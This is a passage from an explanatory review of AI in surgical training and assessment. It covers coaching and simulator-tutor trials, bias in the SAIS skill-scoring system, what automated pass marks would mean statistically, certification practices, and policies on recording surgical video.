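The SmartCoach trial is stronger evidence, because Wu and colleagues randomly assigned surgeons to groups, and experienced surgeons scored the main outcome. They enrolled 22 junior surgeons from 10 hospitals, and nine in each group finished. Each surgeon did five operations. After each one, those in the coaching group spent 30 minutes online with a senior surgeon, discussing a report from software also called SurgSmart. The report covers the phases of the operation and scores the critical view. The other group spent the time on textbooks or online surgical material.

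On a rating form for gallbladder removal, the coached surgeons' median score rose from 31 to 40, and the self-study group's from 34 to 38. Wu and colleagues concede that the final two-point gap does not look clinically important. The groups differed more in obtaining the critical view: seven of the nine coached surgeons did so in their last operation, compared with one of the nine who studied alone. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on only one operation per surgeon.

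The trial can't show how much the software contributed, because the control group had neither the software nor the coach. A senior surgeon who watched the same videos without AI might have achieved as much. The software may have saved the coach time, but the trial didn't measure this.

The coached surgeons achieved better views but had about as many adverse events in their last operations as the other group (15 versus 16), most of them bleeding. However, 18 operations are too few to reveal a modest benefit. The trial also excluded patients with badly inflamed gallbladders. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Withai, a technology company in Chengdu, but they declared no conflicts of interest.

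#### SurgSmart in the operating room

The 2026 SurgSmart study collected videos and reports between May and October 2024 from three hospitals that had already installed the system. If each surgeon's score had been as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of 15 or more of the 18 improving would have been only about 0.4%. The improvement was probably not due to chance, but without a comparison group, it could have come from the extra attention, as in Tel Aviv. Surgeons also had the live check available during these operations, so the scores don't show whether they would obtain the view as often without it.

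### AI tutors in simulators

Trainees can practise on a simulator as often as they like, and AI tutors are meant to teach them when no expert is available. In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) combined four studies with 70 to 97 participants each, all medical students or junior interns. In the table, a positive difference means the figure was higher with the AI tutor.

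| Measure | Difference from expert teaching (95% confidence interval) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's expertise score, from −1 to 1 | 0.25 (−0.25 to 0.76) | One trial accounts for the whole difference; without it, the result is 0.00 |
| Experts' OSATS rating, from 1 to 7 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) | 80% of the weight comes from a study with a high risk of bias |
| Mental effort caused by the way of teaching | 0.23 (0.05 to 0.41) | No longer significant if one trial is left out |

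Hanna and colleagues conclude that AI tutors and experts are about equally effective, and that the evidence does not support replacing human teachers. Their evidence is more limited than it seems. The three randomised trials all come from one group at McGill University in Montreal and use the same simulated brain operation. The fourth study, a Taiwanese pilot on suturing that dominates the OSATS result, tested an AI-assisted course led by experts, so it does not show what an AI tutor achieves alone.

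The wider literature is weaker still. Hanna and colleagues describe another 36 studies and rate 21 at high risk of bias. Most developed or checked a scoring tool rather than comparing ways of teaching. *Transforming Surgical Training With AI Techniques for Training, Assessment, and Evaluation* (Escobar-Castillejos, Barrera-Animas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies and found small samples, no standard measures and too little external validation. Some results are encouraging. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills* describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which AI feedback improved needle handling among trainees who started with lower scores.

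#### Eighty-seven students and a virtual tumour

The newest McGill trial tested who should deliver the feedback. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, analysed data from 87 medical students who had never used the simulator. The students tried to remove a virtual brain tumour without harming the tissue around it, using two handles that gave a sense of touch, one for forceps and one for a suction device.

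The AI tutor checked five measures every 0.2 seconds: the force on each of the two instruments, the distance between their tips, and the risks of bleeding and of injuring healthy tissue. It registered an error when a student was more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for over a second. What happened next depended on the group:

- In the first group, the tutor spoke a correction aloud.
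- In the second, it alerted a neurosurgical resident, who read out the same words.
- In the third, it alerted a resident who could explain the problem in any way.

Each student did six five-minute practice tasks, with feedback from the second to the fifth, and then a more realistic 13-minute operation. The AI scored each task and the operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

| Task | Free-speaking resident compared with the AI voice |
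|---|---|
| Fifth practice, with feedback | 0.26 higher (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.43) |
| Sixth practice, without feedback | No significant difference |
| Realistic operation, without feedback | 0.20 higher (0.06 to 0.34) |

The students taught by a resident who could speak freely did better in the realistic operation, which suggests that they had learned more. But their lead was not significant in the sixth practice, so some of the earlier gap may have come from better prompting during practice. One resident taught this whole group and may simply have been a good teacher.

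The AI both guided the teaching and scored the outcome. This is less of a problem in this trial than in the Tel Aviv study, because all three groups trained on the same measures and were compared with one another. But because every group trained on those measures, the trial cannot show whether AI feedback is better than none, or better than an expert working without AI. Hanna and colleagues included the trial in their comparison with expert teaching even though no group had an expert without AI.

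### Meeting the target and losing speed

An earlier McGill experiment did include students who got no feedback. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) looked at what else changed when an AI tutor taught students to meet four targets: the bleeding rate, the distance between the instrument tips, and the greatest force and acceleration of the non-dominant hand. An algorithm had picked these from 270 measures because they best separated experts from novices.

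The 23 students with the tutor met all four targets after five attempts, but 52 other measures changed in this group and not in the 23 students without feedback. The researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about nine changes.

By the end, the tutored students damaged less healthy tissue than the others and were within the range of 14 neurosurgeons. But they moved their dominant hand more slowly than students who had received no teaching, by about half of the neurosurgeons' average speed, and removed the tumour more slowly, by about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate. On both measures, they ended up further from the neurosurgeons than the untaught students did.

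A measure can separate experts from novices without being what makes the experts good. Experts keep acceleration low because they have steady control of the instrument, but a novice can do it just by slowing down. For a smooth movement over a distance D that takes a time T, the peak acceleration is proportional to

D / T²

A student who takes twice as long over each movement therefore cuts peak acceleration to a quarter without gaining any control. The target applied only to the non-dominant hand, but students also had to keep the two instruments close together, which may be why the dominant hand slowed down too.

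The same thing can happen with any score that people try to raise. If a hospital rewarded short operations, surgeons could save time by checking less. Surgeons in Tel Aviv may have adapted similarly to the platform's rule about the first cut. One safeguard is to test people on measures not included in the feedback, as Fazlollahi and colleagues did.

Slowness may also be acceptable in a beginner. Expert raters who did not know which students had used the tutor gave those students higher marks, both overall and for economy of movement. In McGill Reporter's *Assessing unintended consequences in AI-based neurosurgical training*, the study's senior author, Rolando Del Maestro, argues that surgical educators need to help develop and monitor such tutors. Someone has to decide how much speed to give up for safety, and an algorithm that picks targets by how well they separate experts from novices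 does not make that judgement.

### Does reliance on AI weaken surgeons' own judgement?

Wrong advice can mislead doctors when they receive it, as the mammogram experiment showed, but this doesn't establish that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. To test that, researchers would have to measure how well surgeons operate without AI, before and after months of using it.

Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, conclude that such a loss is plausible but not established in cardiac surgery. They argue that a trainee who gets prompts at every step could complete an operation without learning the anatomy, the order of steps or what to do when something goes wrong. The trainee would then struggle if the software failed, and it is most likely to fail in unusual cases because developers train it mainly on routine ones. This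 argument is reasonable but remains conjecture.

None of the feedback studies tests whether surgeons lose existing skill by relying on AI. The McGill students did some tasks without feedback, but in the same 90-minute session, and they had no established surgical skill to lose. The SurgSmart surgeons had experience, but the study did not report how they later performed without the system.

The timing of the feedback probably matters. SmartCoach's surgeons received their reports after each operation, so they still had to judge the anatomy for themselves while operating. With a live display, surgeons can leave some of that judgement to the software. Velicki and colleagues recommend that training programmes measure unaided skill directly, and that simulator sessions include wrong prompts, failed equipment and cases where the software contradicts what the surgeon sees.

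### From the simulator to the patient

Practice on a simulator can improve real surgery. Velicki and colleagues cite randomised trials from before the current generation of AI in which virtual-reality training improved performance in the operating room. They also cite work in which trainees practised on a simulator until they reached a set standard and became better at keyhole suturing.

No study has shown that AI tutors improve performance in real operations. All four studies in the meta-analysis measured results in simulation, and Giglio and colleagues use "skill transfer" to mean transfer to a harder task on the same machine. The participants were students and interns, whose early progress may be a poor guide to how residents who already operate would improve. SmartCoach did find gains in real operations, but its surgeons learned from their own patients and a human coach rather than a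 simulator.

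## Are the scores fair enough to decide who may operate?

The scores are not yet fair enough to decide who may operate. In the main study of bias against surgeons, software wrongly marked down some groups more often than others, and the affected group varied with the task and the hospital. Even an unbiased score as accurate as the best published ones would fail many competent surgeons if a board applied a pass mark to it. Human examiners also often disagree, which is a good reason to keep developing such scores.

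### Feedback and decisions

A score can serve as feedback, like the reports in the coaching studies. It can also help decide whether a trainee moves up, a board certifies a surgeon, or a hospital grants operating privileges (permission to perform particular operations there). Wrong feedback may waste an hour of a trainee's practice, and a teacher who watches the video can overrule it, but after a wrong decision a competent surgeon may lose work or an unsafe one may keep operating.

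Velicki and colleagues therefore want more evidence before anyone uses an automated score for progression or certification. The evidence should show that the score reflects competence that matters to patients, remains valid across procedures and hospitals, and does not depend on the equipment, the camera angle, the patient's build or the surgeon's preferred style. High accuracy in a laboratory does not show any of this. For now, they favour using the scores for feedback, with a teacher judging whether, for example, long instrument movements come from poor technique, awkward anatomy or a sensible adaptation.

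### SAIS at three hospitals

SAIS is one of the few skill-scoring systems with external validation. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) describes how some of its developers also tested it for bias. They used video of the step in robotic prostate removal where the surgeon joins the bladder to the urethra with about 24 stitches.

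SAIS rates clips of 5 to 30 seconds as low or high skill on two tasks. The standard for needle handling is how often the surgeon has to re-grip the needle, and for needle driving it is how smoothly the surgeon pushes it through tissue. Trained raters labelled the clips by these standards without knowing the surgeon's experience. When raters disagreed, the lowest rating counted.

| Hospital | Use | Videos | Surgeons |
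|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California (USC) | Training and testing | 78 | 19 |
| St. Antonius, Gronau, Germany | Testing only | 60 | 18 |
| Houston Methodist | Testing only | 20 | 5 |

Underskilling means rating a performance lower than it deserves, and overskilling means rating it higher. Software is biased if it makes either mistake at different rates for different groups of surgeons. Kiyasseh and colleagues found both kinds of bias. They measured underskilling bias with the negative predictive value, which here is the share of "low skill" ratings that are right, and overskilling bias with the positive predictive value, the share of "high skill" ratings that are right.

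The next table shows the negative predictive value by experience. "Experts" had performed more than 100 robotic operations.

| Task and hospital | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Needle driving, USC | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Needle driving, Houston | 0.57 | 0.80 |

In Houston, SAIS's low ratings for needle driving were wrong 43% of the time for novices and 20% of the time for experts. At USC, experts were worse off on the same task. Anyone who checked only one of the hospitals would therefore have been wrong about which group was disadvantaged at the other. But the Houston data covered only five surgeons, so the novice figure may reflect the habits of one or two people.

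Low ratings for needle handling were also less reliable when the patient's prostate was small (49 millilitres or less). At St. Antonius, they were right 80% of the time for small prostates and 93% of the time for larger ones. In Houston, the figures were 73% and 88%. Surgeons rarely choose patients by prostate size, so a score could penalise them for the patients their hospital treats.

#### A gap that equal treatment would also produce

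Part of the difference between novices and experts may come from the measure itself. The human raters gave low ratings to 65% of novices' performances and 45% of experts'. Suppose software classifies 75% of low-skill clips and 75% of high-skill clips correctly, whoever is operating. The share of its low ratings that are right would be

novices: 0.65 × 0.75 / (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25) = 0.85

experts: 0.45 × 0.75 / (0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.25) = 0.71

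These values are close to the 0.85 and 0.75 for needle driving at USC, so SAIS may have treated the two groups there similarly. The mix of clips does not explain the gap in needle handling at USC, where novices had the lower value even though the mix should have favoured them. It does not explain the gap in Houston either, unless novices there had far fewer low-skill clips than experts.

Kiyasseh and colleagues checked for a related problem by retraining SAIS on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips from each group, and the gap remained. But they did not change the test clips, so a gap caused by the mix of test clips would also have remained.

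The example also shows why "fair" needs a definition. The imaginary software wrongly gives a low rating to 25% of skilled performances in both groups, but 15% of novices' low ratings are wrong, compared with 29% of experts'. As long as the groups differ in how often they perform poorly, software with the same error rates for both can't also give them equally reliable low ratings. A board would have to choose which kind of equality it wants and how large a gap to tolerate. Mittermaier, Raza and Kvedar (2023), in *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications*, regard the second question as still open.

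### Training on the frames that matter

Kiyasseh and colleagues suspected that SAIS was basing its ratings partly on irrelevant frames. To address this, they developed TWIX ("training with explanations"), which adds a small network that predicts each frame's importance to the rating. Two raters provided its training data by marking the stretches of each low-skill USC clip that justified the rating, such as a moment when the surgeon had to re-grip the needle. Where their marks differed, the researchers kept only the overlap, so 0–5 and 1–6 seconds became 1–5 seconds.

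Training then minimises two penalties together:

total loss = loss for a wrong skill rating + loss for wrong frame importance

The network now incurs a penalty for picking out the wrong frames, even if it gets the rating right. The table shows how TWIX changed the negative predictive value for whichever group had the lower one.

| Task and hospital | Surgeons grouped by | Change for the worse-off group |
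|---|---|---|
| Needle driving, USC | Experience | +20% or +32% (the paper gives both) |
| Needle driving, USC | Prostate size | +19% |
| Needle driving, St. Antonius | Prostate size | +1% |
| Needle handling, USC | Experience | +2% |

The lower figure in the first row is more plausible. A 32% rise from 0.75 would give 0.99, which would mean almost no wrong low ratings, but the area under the curve for all surgeons rose only from 0.821 to 0.843.

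TWIX helped most at the hospital that supplied the marked frames. In Houston it helped only occasionally, and where the model's performance for the worse-off group fell, its overall performance fell too. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that surgeons in Houston perform the task differently, which would be a case of domain shift.

Two other remedies reduced underskilling in needle handling at USC more than TWIX did, but both made overskilling about 7% worse. Adding medium-skill clips to the training data reduced underskilling by 3.7%, and first training on about 8 million unlabelled images reduced it by 7.7%. TWIX reduced underskilling by 3% and overskilling by 4%. Its gains are small, but a remedy that wrongly fails fewer people by wrongly passing others would be bad for patients.

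The team also tested SAIS on medical students stitching a gel model. SAIS wrongly marked down men more often than women, and TWIX narrowed the gap. The study did not compare practising surgeons by sex, race or ethnicity because some groups had too few surgeons. It also covered only two suturing skills, used stored video, and did not use the scores to make real decisions.

Bias can affect feedback as well as ratings. A companion study, *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, compared the frames that the software highlighted to explain its ratings with those that people chose. They often matched, but the match could be closer for some groups of surgeons than for others. A surgeon in a group with poorer matches might therefore get a fair rating but a misleading explanation of what to work on. TWIX also reduced these differences.

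### When the human labels are biased

Later research has also considered bias in the people who label the videos. In *Quantifying the Effect of Implicit Bias on Performance*, Narayanan, Sasi Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained software on one expert's ratings of capsulorhexis, the step in cataract surgery where the surgeon opens the membrane around the lens. They then altered the test ratings in steps of 10% to favour women or men, without changing the software.

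In the researchers' own set of 99 videos, the area under the curve started at 0.80. Each step lowered it by 2.5% when the false ratings favoured women and by 9.5% when they favoured men. In 97 public videos, it started at 0.62, and the reductions were 1.9% and 0.8% respectively. Because bias towards men did more damage in the first set and bias towards women did more in the second, the results support only the general point that fair software can look inaccurate when raters are biased. By the same logic, software that shares the raters' bias can look accurate, and a board that checked it only against those raters would not notice the bias.

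It is uncertain how biased raters of surgical video are. In *Does Implicit Bias in Raters Affect their Assessment of Skill* (Sasi Kumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), 37 online workers compared pairs of 30-second clips. About half saw made-up names and pictures that presented the surgeons as Black or White. Parity, where 1 means that race made no difference, was 0.86 overall, 0.78 for pairs that were hard to tell apart and 1.00 for easy pairs. One would expect this pattern if people fall back on prejudice when the evidence is unclear. But the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 0.68 to 1.09, so chance could explain it, and online workers may not judge as surgeons do.

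Neither study repeats the SAIS test on practising surgeons, so the main direct evidence is still the 2023 results, which included five surgeons at one of the three hospitals.

### Whom would a pass mark fail?

Random error alone can make a pass mark unfair. Suppose, using invented figures, that a board uses software to score one video from each of 1,000 surgeons on the OSATS scale, with a pass mark of 20 out of 35. Of these surgeons, 900 have a true score above the mark. The software's scores differ from the true scores by a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points and favours no group.

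| True score | Surgeons | Chance of failing | Number who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points above the mark | 150 | 0.02% | 0 |
| 5 above | 300 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 3 above | 300 | 7% | 20 |
| 1 above | 150 | 31% | 46 |
| 1 below | 70 | 69% | 48 |
| 3 below | 30 | 93% | 28 |

The software fails 144 surgeons, 68 of whom are competent, and passes 24 of the 100 who should have failed. Yet it is a good system by the usual measure, because its scores correlate with the true ones at 0.78, close to the 0.81 for the Japanese software that scored keyhole colon surgery.

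That software's results suggest a similar problem. According to the trade magazine OR Manager, it identified low scorers with a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 93.3%. Among the 1,000 invented surgeons, those rates would correctly flag 82 and wrongly flag 60. The two figures may have been swapped. The test used 60 videos, so a sensitivity of 82.2% can only mean that the software identified 37 of 45 low-scoring videos, and it is unlikely that three-quarters of the videos were low-scoring. If the figures were swapped, the software would wrongly flag 160 surgeons.

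Scoring more operations helps if the errors are random. Averaging four videos per surgeon halves the typical error to 1 point, and the number of competent surgeons who fail drops from 68 to 24. But averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs every time, such as a penalty for an unusual technique. If a surgeon's true score is 1 point above the pass mark and the software always deducts 2 points, on top of its random error, the surgeon fails 69% of the time with one video and 84% with four. The failure rate rises because averaging shrinks the random errors that sometimes lifted the surgeon's score above the mark.

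A board could instead have experts watch the video of each surgeon who gets a failing score. The experts would then review 144 surgeons rather than 1,000 and could clear most of the 68 who wrongly failed. They would still miss the 24 who wrongly passed.

### How consistent human examiners are

Japan has certified keyhole surgeons from video since 2004, which offers a human standard to compare AI scores with. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* reports that two judges independently mark an unedited recording without knowing whose it is. Over four years, 537 of 1,114 surgeons passed. The judges' agreement was only 0.31 in the first year, but it improved after the organisers revised the criteria and held meetings to settle differences. *Impact of the endoscopic surgical skill qualification system on conversion to laparotomy* puts the current pass rate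 for the colon examination at about 20% to 30%.

In the urology version, Matsuda and Terachi (2011) found that the two referees agreed on pass or fail for 65.7% of videos. Overall, 62.3% of applicants passed. If each referee passed about that share, they would have agreed on 53% of videos by chance, so kappa would be only about 0.27. Second-time applicants passed about as often as first-time applicants (64.1% and 62.2%). The second-time applicants may have improved since their first attempt, or the result may depend heavily on which referees an applicant gets.

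Software would not have to be very accurate to compete with this. A finished program can also give the same video the same score every time, which two referees cannot. But if it learns from such referees' marks, it will also learn any prejudice they share. Surgeons who passed the Japanese examination have also had fewer complications than those who failed, although case difficulty could explain part of the difference. Automated scores mostly lack this kind of evidence.

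### What automation offers, and what it may penalise

Automated scoring is appealing in practice because expert time is scarce. In *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment*, Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues cite Lendvay's estimate that sending an expert to watch an operation in person can cost more than $1,000. They doubt that video review can expand far unless AI does some of the viewing, particularly if reviewers expect payment. Software could score every operation a trainee records, while a teacher might score only a few a year. It also does not need the surgeon's name, sex or reputation.

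In Asian HHM's *AI in the Operating Room*, the makers of EMMA, a scoring tool for robotic surgery, argue that a numerical record others can check is easier to defend in a privileging decision than someone's recollection. They have an interest in saying so, but the weakness they describe is real, because a head of department who writes a reference from memory leaves the surgeon no record to challenge. Surgeons can challenge a score, though, only if they can see the video and the reasons behind it.

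*Enhancing Surgical Performance in Cardiothoracic Surgery with Innovations from Computer Vision* (2024) raises the objection that surgeons with unusual methods could lose marks even when those methods make no difference to patients. The same might happen to surgeons who adapt their technique to their own build or to the room. Retraining on more data won't fix this unless the data include enough good surgeons who work in those ways.

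Surgeons might also change how they operate in order to pass, much as the McGill students slowed down to meet their tutor's targets. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, warns that efficiency measures may reward speed over safety, because robots record movements and operating time but not later complications.

### Where boards and colleges stand

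The American Board of Surgery certifies general surgeons in the United States but has never rigorously assessed how well they operate, according to Pryor and colleagues. Candidates take written and oral examinations, and the director of their training programme vouches for their technical skill.

The board invited 546 surgeons who had answered an earlier survey to join its pilot of video assessment, and 274 took part. They uploaded videos of their own keyhole or robotic operations and scored one another's without knowing who had operated. The pilot ran on three commercial platforms but did not use the AI analysis they offered. Of the 169 surgeons who answered the final survey, 77% wanted video assessment in continuing certification and 58% wanted it in initial certification. Two-thirds thought it could help identify underperforming surgeons.

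The support is probably inflated, because most people who received the first survey didn't answer it and participants earned credit towards their continuing education. Pryor and colleagues conclude that video deserves a place in certification, but they propose starting with a low-stakes version that only requires surgeons to take part and receive feedback. They add that some US centres reportedly already use video assessment when deciding which practising surgeons may operate.

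The board has chosen frequent human judgement for assessing trainees. Since July 2023, teachers have submitted short assessments of residents on defined tasks, known as entrustable professional activities. From 2028, these assessments will count towards admission to the board's examinations, according to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025).

Other bodies also keep people in charge of the decision:

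- The European examination in keyhole surgery combines 100 multiple-choice questions with clinical scenarios and practical tasks. *Fellowship of the European Board of Surgery* counts 119 candidates between 2018 and 2024.
- An international panel on robotic training wants validated, objective measures to replace subjective ones, but would have a qualified supervisor certify the trainee, as *Development of a robotic training curriculum for visceral and gastrointestinal surgical trainees* reports.
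- The Society of University Surgeons holds that AI should complement the relationship between teacher and learner, in its *Position statement from the Society of University Surgeons* (2026).

Some surgeons expect this to change. In *An Australian perspective of using video for the assessment of laparoscopic surgery*, general surgeons who did not routinely record their operations still expected video to be used for formal assessment, and were mostly positive about AI. At a conference of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella body for US specialty boards, the surgeon Ozanan Meireles suggested that boards may one day test how well surgeons work with AI, including whether they can explain their reasoning when their judgment differs from its output. ABMS's *AI May Enhance Clinical Skills, Competence* (2026) presents this as his view, not as policy.

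### Who may see the recordings

Scoring surgeons requires keeping video traceable to them, and many hospitals have no settled rules for that. For *Adoption of routine surgical video recording*, Yiu, Lam and colleagues (2024) sent freedom-of-information requests to hospital trusts in England and Wales about their practice. Only 42% of those that replied had a policy governing recordings, according to India Education Diary's *Variability in Surgery Video Recording Practices Evident Across the NHS, Study Finds*. Some stored video on their own systems and others with outside companies, and the rules on consent and access varied.

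Consent rules protect patients more than surgeons. Guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, does not require separate consent for recordings made inside the body if nobody can identify the patient. *Many Ethical Considerations if Surgeons Record Procedures* is stricter, recommending that patients always know about the recording and that hospitals hide faces and other identifying details unless the patient agrees to show them. Nearly all the patients in the German survey would let the hospital store video, but one surgeon in the American pilot reported that many patients had refused.

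The American pilot accepted only video from inside the body, to reduce the risk of breaching confidentiality. Even so, 26% of those surveyed said their hospital's legal policies were a barrier, and most were concerned about liability.

Little published evidence exists on how courts or disciplinary panels would treat an automated skill score. In the United States, whether a patient's lawyer can obtain the video depends largely on state law and on whether the hospital keeps it in the patient's record or in a protected file for quality review. The video could clear a surgeon as easily as incriminate one. A low score would be much weaker evidence than the video, because it describes technique in general and can't show that a particular movement caused an injury.

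A more immediate problem for hospitals is that surgeons have a reason not to record, or to submit only their best work, if managers can later use training videos to discipline them. The Florida hospital that put cameras in its operating rooms dealt with this by promising beforehand not to punish mistakes. A hospital that wants to use scores to decide privileges can't make quite the same promise, but it can base the decision on a set of consecutive operations recorded specifically for that purpose and leave out the everyday feedback videos.
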